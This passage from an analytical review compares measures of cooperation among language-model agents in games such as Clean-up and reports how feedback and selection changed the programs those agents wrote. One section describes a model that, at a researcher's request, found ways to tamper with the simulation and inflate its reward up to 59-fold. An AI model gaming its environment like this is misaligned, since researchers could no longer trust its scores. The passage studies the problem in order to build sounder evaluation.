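Including measures of cooperation in feedback can help agents cooperate. Gallego had language models improve their Clean-up programs over three rounds of feedback, which gave either the average reward alone or the average reward plus efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. With the added measures, Gallego still instructed the models to maximise reward. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra measures raised efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54.

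Gallego's explanation is that two opposite failures both lower the reward. If too few agents clean, pollution stops the apples from growing, and if too many clean, the group wastes effort. Reward alone therefore gives the model no indication of whether more or fewer agents should clean. The other measures distinguish the two failures, because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. The programs are consistent with this explanation. One produced with reward alone let only four of the ten agents ever clean, at fixed pollution levels, while another produced with the extra measures sent more cleaners as pollution rose.

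The gain is less certain than it looks from the averages, because each average comes from three runs and the efficiency ranges overlap (1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone, 1.44 to 3.49 with the extra measures). Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 1.14 to 1.37. In Gathering, where reward alone already shows what to fix, the extra measures made almost no difference.

In these runs the measures were information and not the goal. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* made them the goal. A coding agent rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the program-writing model used, and kept only the changes that raised a chosen score. The results for Clean-up with Gemini are averages over the runs in each condition:

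| Selected for | Total per step | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Highest total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Best lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

Selecting programs for the group's total also raised equality, but it left the worst-off agent worse off. The programs got their high totals by assigning some agents to clean permanently. Equality could still rise because it measures the gaps between agents relative to the group's total, which had grown by two-thirds. A researcher who looked only at efficiency and equality would have seen both improve and missed the harm.

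Selecting for the highest minimum return among agents led to programs in which agents took turns or all switched jobs together. This reduced the total return by only 1% with Gemini, but by 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one run with the same target, GEPA, a method for improving prompts, produced a group in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but the average agent lost about 287 points.

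Cheating is a more direct threat. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of cheating, and it found ways for a program to tamper with the simulation instead of playing the game. One cheating agent among nine simple ones raised its reward from 17 to 1,000 (59-fold). Among nine well-designed agents, it raised its reward from 104 to 1,000 (9.6-fold). The first ratio is larger mostly because an honest agent earned so little in the weaker group.

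Some of these cheats benefited the other agents too, so the social measures improved along with the reward. One raised efficiency to 5.99, compared with 2.75 for the best honest set-up. The formulas worked as intended, though Ng and Shen describe the cheats as exploiting the definitions of the measures. The problem was that the game being scored was no longer the one the researchers had designed. The three scores in the style of Lerer and Peysakhovich would have the same weakness, since they too rely on the returns the simulator reports.

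Gallego asked for this behaviour, and ordinary runs showed no sign of it. An inspection of the 12 final set-ups in the later paper also found no gaming of the score. The experiment shows that current models can cheat in this way when told to, but it doesn't show how often they would do so under strong pressure to score well.

Researchers could guard against misleading results by checking them with several established measures, but few measures are widely shared. Du and colleagues found that researchers studying mixed-motive games agree on reporting the total return, but that there is otherwise "little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness". Many measures apply to only one game or method, such as the waste cleared in Clean-up, the share of coins of an agent's own colour in Coins, or how often agents send gifts. The group in which all the agents cleaned and none ate would have scored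 very well on waste cleared.

New measures have continued to appear since that review. Ng and Shen define the "adversarial robustness" of a mechanism such as mediation as its ability to keep honest agents' utility positive under an optimised attack. Mediation met this definition, since the strongest attack they found lowered honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but a mechanism that lost 90% would also meet it because the utility would still be positive.

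### What the three measures rule out together

Defenders of the three measures can reply that these are diagnostic tools for games researchers already understand, not proof that an agent is cooperative. On this view, it matters little if one measure misses a problem that another catches. Always-cooperate has excellent efficiency but fails on safety, and always-defect does the reverse. Handshake does well on both but fails on incentive compatibility. An extorter does well on safety and incentive compatibility but earns almost nothing extra with its own copy. Gallego's results with richer feedback also support this view, since several measures together revealed failures that reward alone could not.

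This defends well against many faults within a game, though not all, because Gullible still passes all three tests. It does not help the buyers, because all three formulas use only the players' returns, and no combination of them can measure a loss to anyone else. The remedy has to come from outside the formulas, for example by reporting alongside the scores what buyers or other affected people gain and lose.

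The designers of the pricing experiments could measure collusion because they had written the demand equation and could calculate the competitive price from it. In a real market, nobody has that equation, and firms rarely disclose how their software works. Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is notoriously hard to detect from market outcomes alone.
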